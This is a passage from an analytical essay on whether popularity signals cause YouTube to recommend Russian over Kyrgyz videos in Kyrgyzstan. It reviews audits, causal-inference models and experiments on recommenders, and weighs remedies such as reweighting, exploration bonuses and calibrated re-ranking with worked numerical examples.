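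The cause of a skew also affects who should fix it and how. If hardly anyone made science videos in a language, public money for video makers would help more than a new ranking formula. If YouTube had mistaken a village for a city, YouTube would be responsible for correcting the error, and few people would object. An explanation can't excuse a company that knows about a harm and could easily prevent it, but it can show whether the company is in that position.

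Escher and colleagues support their case by citing a sentence from Goodrow's post, which says that the company's duty to its users and the wider public can outweigh signals such as clicks, watch time and survey answers. That sentence was about misinformation and other content that YouTube considers harmful. YouTube has kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and began demoting sensational tabloid material in 2015. In 2019, it began demoting what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time people spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%.

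None of this commits YouTube to protecting small languages. The closest the post comes is saying that since 2017 the company has checked its machine learning for fairness across protected groups. That passage gives the LGBTQ+ community as its example and doesn't mention language. But given these interventions, YouTube can't claim that it only passes on what viewers choose. The company decides which results of following viewers it will tolerate, and a Kyrgyz parent can reasonably ask why it tolerates this one.

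YouTube could answer that demoting tabloid material is easier to defend than showing bilingual people more videos in the smaller language. When it demoted tabloid material, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so viewers apparently lost little. The language change might reduce watch time, and Russian is not harmful in the way that false medical advice is. The fieldwork also found that many adults in Bishkek regard Russian as essential for a good career, so promoting Kyrgyz to all of them would go against the wishes of some parents.

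### Choices made from an unequal page

The best defence of basing recommendations on what people watch is that it respects their choices. People know better than a company what they enjoy and which languages they want to use. If a bilingual adult watches mostly Russian videos, a platform that fills the page with Kyrgyz ones treats that person as a means of saving a language. A recommender that learns from behaviour can also adapt to a village, a diaspora family or a teenager learning Korean without anyone writing a policy for each.

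This defence is weaker the more viewers' choices depend on what the page shows them. Suppose a bilingual viewer has a 20% chance of watching each video shown in language B and a 10% chance of watching each one in language A. The viewer's first page has two B videos and eight A videos. On average, the viewer will watch 0.4 B videos and 0.8 A videos from that page, so two thirds of the views go to A even though the viewer is twice as likely to watch any given B video. A researcher who looked only at the viewing history would wrongly conclude that the viewer prefers A.

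If each later page matches the mix of videos watched on the previous page, the share of B videos rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. The defence is sound in this example, because following the viewer corrects the unfair start and eventually overcorrects it. This only happens if the first page includes some B videos and the platform keeps responding to what the viewer watches.

Now suppose the viewer likes both languages equally, with a 10% chance of watching each video. If the first page has 20% B videos, about 20% of what they watch will be in B, and later pages will stay at 20%. If the first page has 80% B videos, later pages will stay at 80%. The viewer is content in both cases, and the platform can truthfully claim to match their behaviour. But the viewer's choices didn't produce the split, so they can't justify it. Someone has to decide how to treat people who have no strong preference,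 and that decision matters a lot to video makers in the smaller language.

Satisfaction surveys do not solve this problem, because viewers rate only videos they have watched. A parent might give a Russian cartoon five stars but would have rated a Kyrgyz one just as highly. The rating shows that the recommendation was good, but not that it was better than the alternative.

Engineers at YouTube already accept that people don't always want what they watch. In the interview, Goodrow recalled staying up to watch the film *Under Siege 2* on television and wishing the next day that he had gone to bed or read a book. YouTube introduced surveys to capture these later judgements. To respect a person's choices, a company first has to decide which ones count: the click, the hours watched, the rating the next day or a wish such as "I want my children to hear Kyrgyz". YouTube's published signals capture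 that kind of wish least.

Viewers can object to recommendations, but many don't know how. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is fewer than half of all participants. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. In the study's automated tests, neither building up an interest in a topic nor trying to remove it had much effect on the suggestions beside a video.

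Such buttons let a parent reject videos but not ask for ones in Kyrgyz. The Bishkek family ran into this problem when it blocked Russian video makers and ended up with English ones. A platform that offers no way to request a language can't treat a lack of requests as consent. YouTube's preferred-language menu is an obvious place for such a request, but the company has chosen not to let it affect recommendations.

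Preferences may also change with exposure. Suppose a girl likes A and B equally at first, but after a year of mostly A videos she finds B dull, and her chance of watching a B video falls from 10% to 5%. A recommender that follows her taste will then show her even more A. This matches her current taste, but earlier recommendations helped create that taste. Escher and colleagues think this is happening in Bishkek, where children quote Russian videos and prefer to speak Russian. They can't tell from their fieldwork how much of this is due to YouTube and how much to schools, parents and the low status of Kyrgyz among city children, some of whom said they were ashamed of how they spoke it. But they found that the process can start early, since toddlers who could not yet talk helped pick videos by pointing at the pictures.

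A platform could test the defence by showing bilingual viewers equal numbers of comparable videos in both languages for several weeks and recording what they watch. If adults still mostly chose Russian, following their choices would be much easier to defend. The result would be harder to interpret for toddlers, because a few weeks of new videos could change the preference the test was meant to measure.

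## Is popularity the cause of the language skew?

Popularity may have caused part of the language skew in Kyrgyzstan, but nobody has published a test that shows it. Escher and colleagues suggested popularity metrics as a possible cause and left the mechanism to future work. Their results count against the simplest version of this idea, that YouTube favours whatever has the most views worldwide. Popularity among nearby or similar viewers could still matter, as could causes unrelated to popularity.

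### What the claim means

Popularity causes a recommendation if changing popularity alone would change the recommendation. In the invented town, 60 people have watched the B video and 1,090 have watched the A video. Suppose someone edited the platform's records to give the B video 1,090 watches too, without changing its content, its language or who can understand it. If the platform then showed it to more bilingual viewers, popularity signals affect its exposure. If nothing changed, the platform was responding to something else.

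For a whole language, popularity's contribution is the share of the gap that would close if popularity signals were equalised across languages. Suppose 40% of a child's recommendations would be in Kyrgyz if they matched the chosen baseline, but the actual figure is 18%. If equalising the signals raised it to 29%, popularity would account for 11 of the 22 missing percentage points.

A platform can have strong popularity bias without any effect on its language mix, if hits crowd out obscure videos equally in both languages. Finding popularity bias therefore does not show that it causes the language skew. The bias reduces a language's share of recommendations only if that language has fewer hits among the videos competing for a particular viewer's page.

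The answer also depends on which popularity signal changes. According to Schirmer and colleagues, researchers often compare measures of popularity bias without making clear which idea of bias each one captures. Claims that popularity causes the skew can be just as vague. A platform could hide the view counter, remove a popularity feature from its ranking model, or retrain the model on data in which every video counts equally. Each change could affect Kyrgyz videos differently.

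### Where confounders enter

Researchers draw such claims as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from a video's potential audience, quality and past exposure to its popularity. The disputed arrow runs from popularity to recommendation. Another runs from recommendation to further exposure, which adds to popularity in the next round.

Quality and audience size can also affect recommendations directly, rather than only through popularity. A system may recommend a well-made cartoon because similar children watched it to the end, even if only a few did. It may also use a video's language to predict who will understand it. Quality and audience size are confounders because they can raise both popularity and recommendations. Past exposure can be one too, for example if a channel's subscribers see each new video regardless of how earlier ones did.

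A confounder such as video quality can make popularity appear to affect recommendations when it doesn't. Suppose a platform has 100 good videos, 80 of them with many views, and 100 poor videos, 20 of them with many views. The platform ignores views and recommends half of the good videos and none of the poor ones. It will recommend about 40 of the 100 widely viewed videos and about 10 of the 100 others, so a large view count seems to quadruple a video's chances. Among good videos, the chance is 50% whatever the view count.

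Comparing videos of equal quality solves the problem in this example, but outsiders have no independent measure of how much children in Bishkek would enjoy each cartoon. View counts can't serve as that measure, because they partly reflect which videos the platform has shown.

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, confirms that last point with a 2022 experiment on a large Asian short-video platform. The platform randomly chose some video makers and raised their videos in its ranking. Among those with fewer than 1,000 followers, the chosen group received 3.7 times as much exposure as the control group and gained 3.9 times as many new followers. Because the choice was random, initial quality can't explain the difference, so the extra exposure must have produced the extra followers, either directly or by encouraging people to make more videos. This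 is good evidence that exposure increases popularity, but the experiment didn't test whether popularity leads to more recommendations.

### Rival causes and the Kyrgyz results

The audit did not vary popularity, but its results can still narrow the list of causes.

| Possible cause | Results it fits | Results it can't explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide popularity | English and wordless videos for Kyrgyz child personas | Equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian videos on Bishkek home pages; lasting Kyrgyz recommendations for adults |
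| Popularity among similar viewers | All of the main results | None clearly, because the audit had no data on similar viewers |
| Supply of suitable videos | Lasting Kyrgyz recommendations for adults but not for children | Equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian videos on home pages |
| Viewers' own demand | Lasting Russian recommendations for Russian child personas | The drift away from Kyrgyz after ten Kyrgyz videos |
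| Poor language detection | Russian results for searches spelled alike in both languages | Kyrgyz results for clearly Kyrgyz searches |
| Location defaults | Similar home pages in the city and the village | Different recommendations for adults and children in the same city |
| Editorial policy | Possibly the difference between adults and children | The persistence of Russian for Russian child personas, unless the policy treats languages differently |

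English hits did not fill the home pages of new users in Bishkek or displace nearly all Kyrgyz videos, and Kyrgyz adult personas did not drift towards videos with larger audiences. Both would have happened if worldwide view totals decided what YouTube recommends.

If YouTube were specifically steering Kyrgyz children towards Russian, Russian videos should have replaced the Kyrgyz ones for the child personas. But the audit reports only English and wordless videos as significantly more common than Kyrgyz at the last step. These videos have the widest possible audience, like the wordless video in the invented town. The drift therefore fits audience size better than a preference for Russian.

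This account also predicts that Russian child personas would drift towards English and wordless cartoons, but they kept getting mostly Russian ones. Russian cartoons may be popular enough to keep being recommended, unlike Kyrgyz ones, or there may be more Russian cartoons to choose from.

The drift could also have started with one video maker. The main channel of D Billions, the Bishkek children's group, was the 35th most viewed on YouTube in late 2024. If any of the ten videos the child personas watched came from the group's Kyrgyz channel, YouTube could then have recommended similar D Billions videos in other languages. The list of videos the personas watched would show whether this was possible.

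Poor language detection can explain some search results but probably not the gap between children's and adult results. The audit's lists mark 15 of the 59 children's search terms (25%) and 37 of the 85 adult terms (44%) as spelled alike in Russian and Kyrgyz. If ambiguous spelling were the main problem, the adult terms should have returned fewer Kyrgyz videos, but they returned more. YouTube might still be worse at recognising spoken Kyrgyz in cartoons than in films, but the audit did not test this.

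A wrong location can't by itself explain why adult and child personas differed, since both browsed from Bishkek. Escher and colleagues noted that many of Google's programming tools did not list Kyrgyzstan as a region. If the recommender had the same gap, it might use viewing patterns from another country, such as Russia or Kazakhstan. But home pages based on those patterns would contain few Kyrgyz videos, and the ones in the study contained many.

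An editorial rule could treat children's videos differently from films and songs. YouTube has said that, for teenagers, it limits repeated recommendations of videos that promote problematic body ideals or show verbal aggression. A rule that favoured established children's channels might disadvantage Kyrgyz channels even if it didn't mention language. There is no evidence that YouTube has such a rule, and the audit could not have detected one.

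Demand is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from popularity, because popularity signals largely reflect demand. If most families in Bishkek prefer Russian cartoons, those cartoons will have more views, and a system that predicts viewing well will recommend them. For popularity itself to cause the skew, different view counts would have to lead to different recommendations even if the families' preferences stayed the same.

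### Would supply alone have produced mostly English?

Escher and colleagues argue against supply as the cause because English is the most common language of uploads, so supply would have produced mostly English recommendations. Their upload figures come from one individual's website, but the random sample of YouTube videos described earlier supports the ranking, with English at 20.1% of videos and Russian at 4.2%. A system that drew at random from the whole catalogue would therefore recommend nearly five English videos for every Russian one. New users in Bishkek got more Russian than English, so worldwide supply cannot be the sole cause.

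It doesn't exclude supply weighted by what people in the region watch. Suppose the share of recommendations in language $l$ follows

$$\text{share}_l\propto N_l\times v_l$$

where $N_l$ is the number of videos in that language and $v_l$ is the average number of views each gets in Kyrgyzstan. For Russian to be twice as common as English, the average Russian video would need about 9.6 times as many local views as the average English one ($2\times20.1/4.2$). That is easy to believe in a country where far more people understand Russian than English. The same reasoning can explain a high share of Kyrgyz, because the few Kyrgyz videos that exist get most of their views from people who live there.

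Search results were also regional. For the adults' original search terms, 84% of the results in languages other than Kyrgyz, Russian and English were in Kazakh or Uzbek. Some of the searches were for Uzbek films, which partly explains this, but a worldwide catalogue would not otherwise produce so much Central Asian material.

However, multiplying the number of videos by the average views per video gives total views, so supply weighted this way measures local popularity. Supply is a separate explanation for the skew only if it works through the number of suitable videos alone.

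Recommendations can skew towards a language just because it has more videos, even if the system ignores views. Suppose YouTube has 10,000 suitable Russian cartoons and 1,000 Kyrgyz ones, the average cartoon is equally good in both languages, and chance determines how well each one matches a particular child's taste. The best match will then be Russian 91% of the time.

Recommendations also affect supply. In the test that Hu and colleagues analysed, small video makers who got extra exposure uploaded 5.87% more videos. If Kyrgyz video makers give up because they get little exposure, a shortage that began with ranking will later look like an independent cause of the language skew.

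### Experiments that changed what people saw

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports the experiment that has come closest to removing popularity from a live recommender. A video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users took the most followed 0.3% of its video makers and randomly selected 15% of them. For eight days in January 2021, it left their videos out of the recommendations for a random tenth of its users. Another tenth served as the control group.

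The average popularity of recommended video creators, measured mainly by followers, fell by 25.64%. Watch time fell by 1.34%, which suggests that viewers valued something in the videos they no longer saw, and that those videos were not popular only because of past exposure. Uploads by users who saw fewer popular creators rose by 2.71%.

This experiment removed popular people but did not change the recommender, which could still use popularity signals to favour the most popular of the remaining videos. Removing those people also removed their videos, so the experiment did not hold content fixed. But it shows that a platform can change the popularity of recommendations for millions of randomly chosen people and measure the result in eight days. If Zeng and colleagues had also recorded languages, they could have seen whether smaller ones gained.

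Signals from other people don't always favour what is already popular. Zhihu, China's largest knowledge-sharing platform, started in 2011 by recommending topics that matched users' existing interests. In 2012 it switched to social filtering, which uses the activity of a user's followers and the people the user follows. Ziwei Cong and Jia Liu treated the switch as a quasi-experiment, a change they did not control but could use for comparison. A summary from HKUST, Liu's university in Hong Kong, reports that users' interests became less concentrated and that popular topics gained significantly fewer subscribers than unpopular ones.

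In an interview for the McDonough School of Business's *The Edge*, Cong said that social filtering led users to form about 15% more social ties and subscribe to roughly 20% fewer questions. It also showed ordinary users more of what their followers read, and those followers tended to have stronger niche interests. By analogy, social filtering might help a small language whose speakers mostly follow one another, but it would do less for bilingual people who mainly follow accounts in the larger language.

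The switch changed the whole method of recommendation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of popularity. New users also had few connections, which gave them little visibility under the new system and could have affected which topics gained subscribers. *When Connections Depress Contributions* (Cong, Liu and Han, 2025), another quasi-experiment, examines how social filtering affects the amount, quality and diversity of what users write, which is another way ranking can affect the supply of content.

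*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) describes a randomised experiment on 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. The experiment separated the effect of seeing a social signal from the effect of being shown different content. One of three groups received articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two received articles shared by their contacts, but only one of these groups could see the contacts' endorsements.

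The endorsements made people slightly more likely to open articles on topics they had not read about in the previous month. The measure of unfamiliar topics among opened articles rose by 0.68%, compared with 2.82% when the algorithm replaced contacts' sharing. Visible social signals can affect clicks even when the method of choosing articles stays the same, though the effect here was small. An endorsement from a friend is more personal than a view count, so hiding the counter under a cartoon might have a smaller or different effect.

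### Causal models that treat popularity as a confounder

Computer scientists have tried to remove popularity's influence using existing records instead of new experiments. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats popularity as a confounder of the relation between an item and its clicks, because popularity affects both which items a platform shows and which ones people click. In the Kyrgyz case, popularity is instead the suspected cause of recommendations, and quality and audience size are the confounders.

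Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely a user $U$ is to click on an item $I$ if popularity had no say in whether the platform showed it:

$$P(C\mid do(U,I))=\sum_z P(C\mid U,I,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $C$ is a click, $z$ is a level of popularity, and "do" marks a variable set by intervention rather than observed. An ordinary recommender in effect replaces $P(z)$ with $P(z\mid I)$, the distribution of popularity levels at which that item appeared.

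Suppose a bilingual viewer clicks on the A video 12% of the time when it is popular and 6% when it is not, and on the B video 14% when it is popular and 7% when it is not. If 90% of A's showings came while it was popular and 90% of B's while it was not, the ordinary averages are 11.4% for A and 7.7% for B. With equal weight on both popularity levels, the averages become 9% for A and 10.5% for B, so B ranks first.

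Zhang and colleagues trained a model that scored each item by multiplying the user's interest in it by its recent popularity raised to a small power. One version dropped the popularity part when making recommendations. Another kept it but used a forecast of each item's popularity in the next period. The table shows the percentage of the items people later chose that appeared in the top 20.

| Data | Ordinary model | Popularity removed | Forecast popularity added |
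|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai, short videos | 0.54% | 1.43% | 2.88% |
| Douban, films | 2.74% | 4.53% | 5.65% |
| Tencent, short videos | 5.53% | 7.15% | 13.98% |

Removing popularity made the model more accurate, which suggests that the ordinary model had counted some of popularity's influence as personal interest. Adding a forecast of popularity improved accuracy again, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that some popularity reflects quality or current trends. However, people could choose only from what they came across, which depended partly on the platforms' recommendations. The forecast may have helped partly because it predicted what the platforms would show.

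Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, drew a direct arrow from an item to its score, separate from how well the item matches the user. Their model multiplies a match score $m$ by a factor $a$ for the item's general appeal and a factor $b$ for how readily the user clicks on anything. It then subtracts the score the item would get with a fixed match value $c$:

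$$m\,a\,b-c\,a\,b=(m-c)\,a\,b$$

Suppose the A video has a match of 0.6 and an appeal of 0.9, the B video has a match of 0.8 and an appeal of 0.6, and $b$ is 1. Before the subtraction, A leads by 0.54 to 0.48. With $c=0.4$, B leads by 0.24 to 0.18. With $c=0.1$, A still leads, so the result depends on the value of $c$ that the engineers choose.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on data sampled so that every item appeared equally often, which favors models that ignore popularity. Zhang and colleagues instead used later choices, which favor models that predict it. Neither kind of test shows what caused a real platform's recommendations.

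Applied to languages, the method would also mix up the effects of language and popularity. In the town, the A video would have higher general appeal partly because more people understand it. Subtracting that appeal would remove this effect of language along with any effect of popularity, and the model has no separate term to distinguish them.

Later work has refined the measure of popularity more than it has tested the causal assumptions. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, a survey, explains the method of Zhang and colleagues and discusses whether popularity bias is always bad. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) traces the spurious link to popularity's effect on both item attributes and ratings. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) adds a measure of popularity for each individual user. This could suit bilingual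 viewers, because a video can be popular with people like them but unknown to everyone else.

### Russian-language search results in 2020

Some evidence suggests that YouTube does not rank search results by engagement alone. For DFRLab's *COVID-19 news in Russian, as seen through YouTube search results*, Andrejs Berdnikovs and Pavel Marozau collected the 50 videos that YouTube ranked as most relevant to the Russian word for "coronavirus" on the morning of 16 June 2020. A video by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had the second-most views and by far the most likes, but it ranked second to last. The top result came from the pro-Kremlin broadcaster Channel One.

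Berdnikovs and Marozau concluded that engagement was not decisive and that videos from large media companies, many with links to a state, were more likely to rank highly. They found no clear political pattern. The news programme of NTV, another pro-Kremlin channel, also ranked low despite having many views.

The finding rules out a ranking by total views, which YouTube says it does not use. It is weaker evidence on whether popularity matters, because all 50 videos had already ranked above the rest of the catalogue, and popularity may have helped them do so. Similarly, height poorly predicts which professional basketball players score most, although it helped them become professionals.

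Video age is another confounder. Three of the top ten results were daily bulletins for 12, 13 and 14 June, so they had only a few days to collect views. A system that favours fresh news will put such videos above older ones with more views, even if it also rewards popularity among videos of the same age. YouTube also said it looked at engagement after a particular search, which total views don't measure.

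The study covered one search term at one moment, and YouTube may have made an exception for a health emergency by preferring established broadcasters. It did not compare how YouTube treated two languages or examine home pages. It gives a reason not to assume that popularity is the cause, but it can't rule popularity out for cartoons in Bishkek.

### Tests that could settle the question

YouTube could run the most direct test by removing popularity signals from the recommendations of a random group of users in Kyrgyzstan. It would need separate groups to test the visible view count, the popularity features in the ranking model and the influence of popularity on training. Each group would also need its own model, because a shared, continuously trained model would learn from the control group's clicks, and popularity would then influence the other groups' recommendations.

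If the share of Kyrgyz recommendations rose among people who understand both languages or have watched mostly Kyrgyz, popularity signals were holding Kyrgyz back. If the share stayed the same, popularity might still matter in combination with something else. For example, YouTube might recommend a cartoon widely only if it has a strong viewing record and YouTube has identified its language correctly. Fixing only one of these would not help a Kyrgyz cartoon that lacks both.

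A platform could instead boost randomly chosen Kyrgyz videos and see whether it recommends them more after the boost ends. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that only the company running a recommender can randomise what it shows, and that it will risk only a little traffic because random recommendations annoy users. Showing Kyrgyz cartoons to children who already watch Kyrgyz would be less risky.

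The boost would also change the viewing histories of the children who saw it. Luo and colleagues pointed out in their study of the sleep-reminder campaign that a recommender learns from how users respond to such an intervention. To isolate what the system learned about the videos, YouTube should measure later recommendations to children who were not part of the boost.

Competition between videos can also distort test results. MSI's *How Content-Sharing Platforms Can Avoid the “Recommender Interference” Penalty* warns that boosting the treated content can bias a test. Suppose 20 Kyrgyz cartoons share 100 showings a day and the platform boosts ten of them. If the boosted ten rise from 50 showings to 70 and the others fall from 50 to 30, the boost looks very effective, but Kyrgyz cartoons still get 100 showings in total. Comparing a group of viewers who get the boost with a group who don't would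 reveal this.

Channel owners could run a smaller version of the experiment without YouTube's help. Balastan, the state-sponsored children's channel, could pick about half of several hundred videos at random and ask schools or television stations to promote them. Its viewing statistics would show whether YouTube later recommended those videos more often than the rest. The extra viewers would have to be real people, since automated views would break YouTube's rules and provide no information about children.

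The remaining test compares the same video in two languages. Researchers could upload each cartoon in Kyrgyz and Russian at the same time, on new channels, with matching titles and pictures. New channels would make the test fairer than comparing existing videos from D Billions' Kyrgyz and main channels, because the main channel has far more viewers. The two versions would need to be separate uploads, because soundtracks attached to a single video share its viewing record.

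The makers would then promote randomly chosen versions until each language had some videos with few views and some with many. Auditors could record what YouTube recommends to simulated bilingual viewers with equal watch histories in both languages.

| What the auditors find | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Russian leads only when it has more views | The video's own popularity matters |
| Russian leads even when views are equal | Something tied to the language matters, such as detection or the record of earlier videos |
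| Promoted versions gain equally in both languages | Popularity matters, but not more for one language |
| Neither language nor views makes a difference | The skew comes from which videos exist or what people choose |

The two audiences would still differ under this design because more people understand Russian. Promoting the videos only to bilingual families would bring the audiences closer. A university in Bishkek and a willing children's channel could do this without access to YouTube's systems.

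## What can reduce the skew, and at what cost?

A platform can try to reduce a language skew before anyone has proved its cause, but a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may change little. Engineers can alter the data a recommender learns from, the model itself or the finished list of recommendations. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that most published remedies for popularity bias alter the model. Platforms can also let viewers choose a language, and governments can require platforms to make local works easier to find.

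### Correcting the record of what people saw

Reweighting gives more weight to reactions that the platform had little chance of recording. Suppose the platform in the invented town shows the A video to a random 90% of its 500 bilingual viewers and the B video to a random 10%. For each video, 10% of the viewers who are shown it watch it, so A gets 45 watches and B gets 5. Dividing each total by the video's chance of being shown gives 50 for both (45/0.9 and 5/0.1), so the videos tie again.

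Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method, called inverse propensity scoring, to the training and testing of recommenders. A model's estimated error becomes

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\,\text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error for one user and item, and $P_{u,i}$ is the chance that the data include that pair.

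One test of weighted estimates used film ratings whose true values were all known, but revealed only 5% of them, mostly for films people liked. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to many one-star films, and another wrongly gave five stars to many four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. An ordinary average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better, because people seldom rate films they dislike. The weighted estimates matched the true errors almost exactly.

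Weighting makes the estimates noisier. In the town, one extra watch adds 10 to the B video's weighted total but only 1.1 to the A video's. Chance alone will commonly put B's total anywhere between 28 and 72, and A's between 43 and 57. Weighting also requires every video to have some chance of being shown, because if the platform never shows the B video, there are no reactions to weight.

Reweighting corrects only for unequal exposure, so even perfect weights would leave the town-wide gap between A's 9% watch rate and B's 6%, which comes from who understands each language. Reweighting restores the tie only if the model also has data on who is bilingual.

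### Reserving places for uncertain videos

Exploration supplies the data that reweighting can't. In Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, engineers at the image-sharing service Pinterest describe a system that adds a bonus to an item's score while few people have seen it:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta\cdot\text{impressions}}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks. In the earlier example, shrinkage gave the B video an estimated watch rate of 7.5% after 100 showings and the A video 9.95% after 10,000. If $\alpha$ is 5 percentage points and $\beta$ is 0.01, B's bonus is 3.5 points and A's is 0.5. With the bonus added, B scores 11.0% and A scores 10.4%. If B's true watch rate turns out to be 2%, its score falls to about 3.9% after 900 showings.

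The bonus made a fairly small difference at Pinterest. In tests on one part of the service, it raised engagement with little-seen items by 3.1%, and a more elaborate version added 5.3%. Setting aside a separate pool of promising new items raised it by 16.9%, and giving the ranking model better information raised it by 18.5%. One of the changes to the ranking model was to hide items' engagement histories at random during training, which made the model rely more on their content.

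Pinterest's engineers also checked where new items dropped out. At one point, many new items reached the ranking stage of the related-items page but ranked too low to appear. In search, they dropped out earlier, during candidate generation. A platform that boosts Kyrgyz videos only at the ranking stage would achieve little if few of them reach that stage.

Gudmundsson and colleagues report that impressions of new content on Pinterest have risen by 350% since 2024. The number of content providers whose share of engagement passes a set threshold rose by 99% in a year, though other changes at the company may have contributed. To measure the value of new content to users, Pinterest withheld it from one group and randomly removed an equal amount of content for another. The extra successful sessions that new content produced grew by 24% in North America between 2024 and 2025, and by 49% elsewhere.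 These results are by region, so they don't show whether smaller languages gained.

Exploration can even reduce a small language's share of recommendations. Suppose B videos normally fill 10% of a bilingual viewer's page but make up only 5% of the new videos the viewer could understand. If the platform gives a fifth of the page to random new videos, B's share falls to 9%. Choosing promising videos instead of random ones could reduce it further. Pinterest's first method used a provider's past engagement to judge its new items, which in the town would give a B channel a lower starting score than an A channel.

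Choosing the right viewers for each video would help more. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) proposes starting with a new item and looking for the people most likely to enjoy it, and reports tests on a large short-video service. In the town, showing a B video to 100 random people produces 6 watches on average, compared with 10 for 100 people who understand B. The platform learns more from the same number of showings and doesn't show anyone a video they can't follow.

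The drawbacks of exploration usually appear before the benefits. Su and colleagues report that exploration often leaves engagement flat or lowers it in ordinary tests. To look for a delayed benefit, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. Survey-based predictions showed fewer of those users having a satisfying day on the platform, and the loss grew over time. They inferred that exploration should raise satisfaction in the long run, because it enlarges the set of videos people can discover. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a minor effect on short-term engagement and more uploads from content providers in a month-long test of a reserved place for new content.

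### Re-ranking a list by language

Calibrated re-ranking leaves the model alone and rearranges its output to match a target mix. In Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, the most common method chooses the list $L$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance}(L)-\lambda\cdot\text{mismatch}(L)$$

Relevance is usually the sum of the items' predicted scores. Mismatch is the distance between the mix in the list and the mix in the user's history, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts.

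Suppose a bilingual viewer's history is 60% B and 40% A, and the model offers ten candidates for a page with five places.

| Candidate | Predicted chance of a watch | Candidate | Predicted chance of a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10.0% | A5 | 9.0% |
| A2 | 9.8% | B2 | 8.8% |
| A3 | 9.6% | A6 | 8.6% |
| A4 | 9.4% | B3 | 8.4% |
| B1 | 9.2% | B4 | 8.0% |

Ranking by prediction alone puts four A videos and one B video on the page. To calibrate the page, the platform fills one place at a time with the video that gives the best total score. Mismatch is the gap between B's share of the list so far and 60%, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so relevance and mismatch count equally. Leaving out the common factor of one half, A1 scores 0.100 − 0.600 = −0.500 for the first place and B1 scores 0.092 − 0.400 = −0.308, so the platform picks B1. The table gives the best option in each language at every step, also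 without that factor.

| Place | Best A option | Best B option | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1: −0.500 | B1: −0.308 | B1 |
| 2 | A1: 0.092 | B2: −0.220 | A1 |
| 3 | A2: 0.023 | B2: 0.213 | B2 |
| 4 | A2: 0.278 | B3: 0.214 | A2 |
| 5 | A3: 0.274 | B3: 0.462 | B3 |

The page now has three B videos and two A videos, exactly the viewer's usual mix. The expected number of watches falls from 0.480 to 0.462, a loss of just under 4%. Two makers of A videos no longer appear on the page. Calibration's effect depends on $\lambda$, and with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the same steps would leave the original five videos in place.

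That 4% may overstate the loss. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a viewer who wants romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. Any single romance film is more likely to suit the viewer than an action film, so the list with the highest total score contains only romance. But if the viewer will watch just one film, the tenth romance adds little, and under the paper's assumptions the best list is 70% romance and 30% action. Similarly, a parent who wants Kyrgyz on three evenings out of ten gains more from a few Kyrgyz videos than a sum of scores reflects.

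Calibration has particular trouble with small shares. If B makes up 5% of someone's history, a page of five videos with no B videos is 5 percentage points off target, while a page with one is 15 points off. The method would therefore leave B out of every page. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe the same problem with rare film genres. A smoothing step can reduce it, and a platform could also match the mix over a week of pages instead of on each page. Re-ranking also can't add videos missing from the candidates, and most of the surveyed methods consider only about the top 100.

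The larger difficulty is that calibration takes its target from the user's history, which may already be skewed. If years of skewed pages have left a bilingual viewer with a history that is 80% in language A, calibration will keep recommendations near that share. One method in the survey combines each user's history with a target that experts set for the whole system. A public broadcaster could use this method to raise the share of a small language, though it would then have to justify the target.

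### Matching each person's taste for hits

Calibration can also target popularity. *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020) presents a method that re-ranks recommendations to match the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's history. Schirmer and colleagues pursued the same goal in 2026 by adjusting the recommender's internal calculations.

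Their measure compares two distributions of popularity. Suppose half of a person's recommended songs have fewer than 500 plays, but 70% of the songs in that person's history do. The recommendations are then too popular for this listener, with a gap of 20 percentage points at that level. The popularity calibration error repeats the comparison at $m$ levels and averages the squared gaps:

$$\text{PCE}(u)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\tau_j-\hat\tau_j)^2$$

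where $\tau_j$ is the share of recommended items below a certain popularity and $\hat\tau_j$ is the share of the user's history below it. With gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points at three levels, the error is 0.028.

To reduce the error, they fed the recommender artificial histories made up entirely of popular items or entirely of obscure ones. The difference between its average internal states for the two sets gave a direction, $v$, that points from popular to obscure. When the recommender serves a real user, the method changes its internal state $x$ to

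$$x^*=x+\lambda\,\hat f(x)\,v$$

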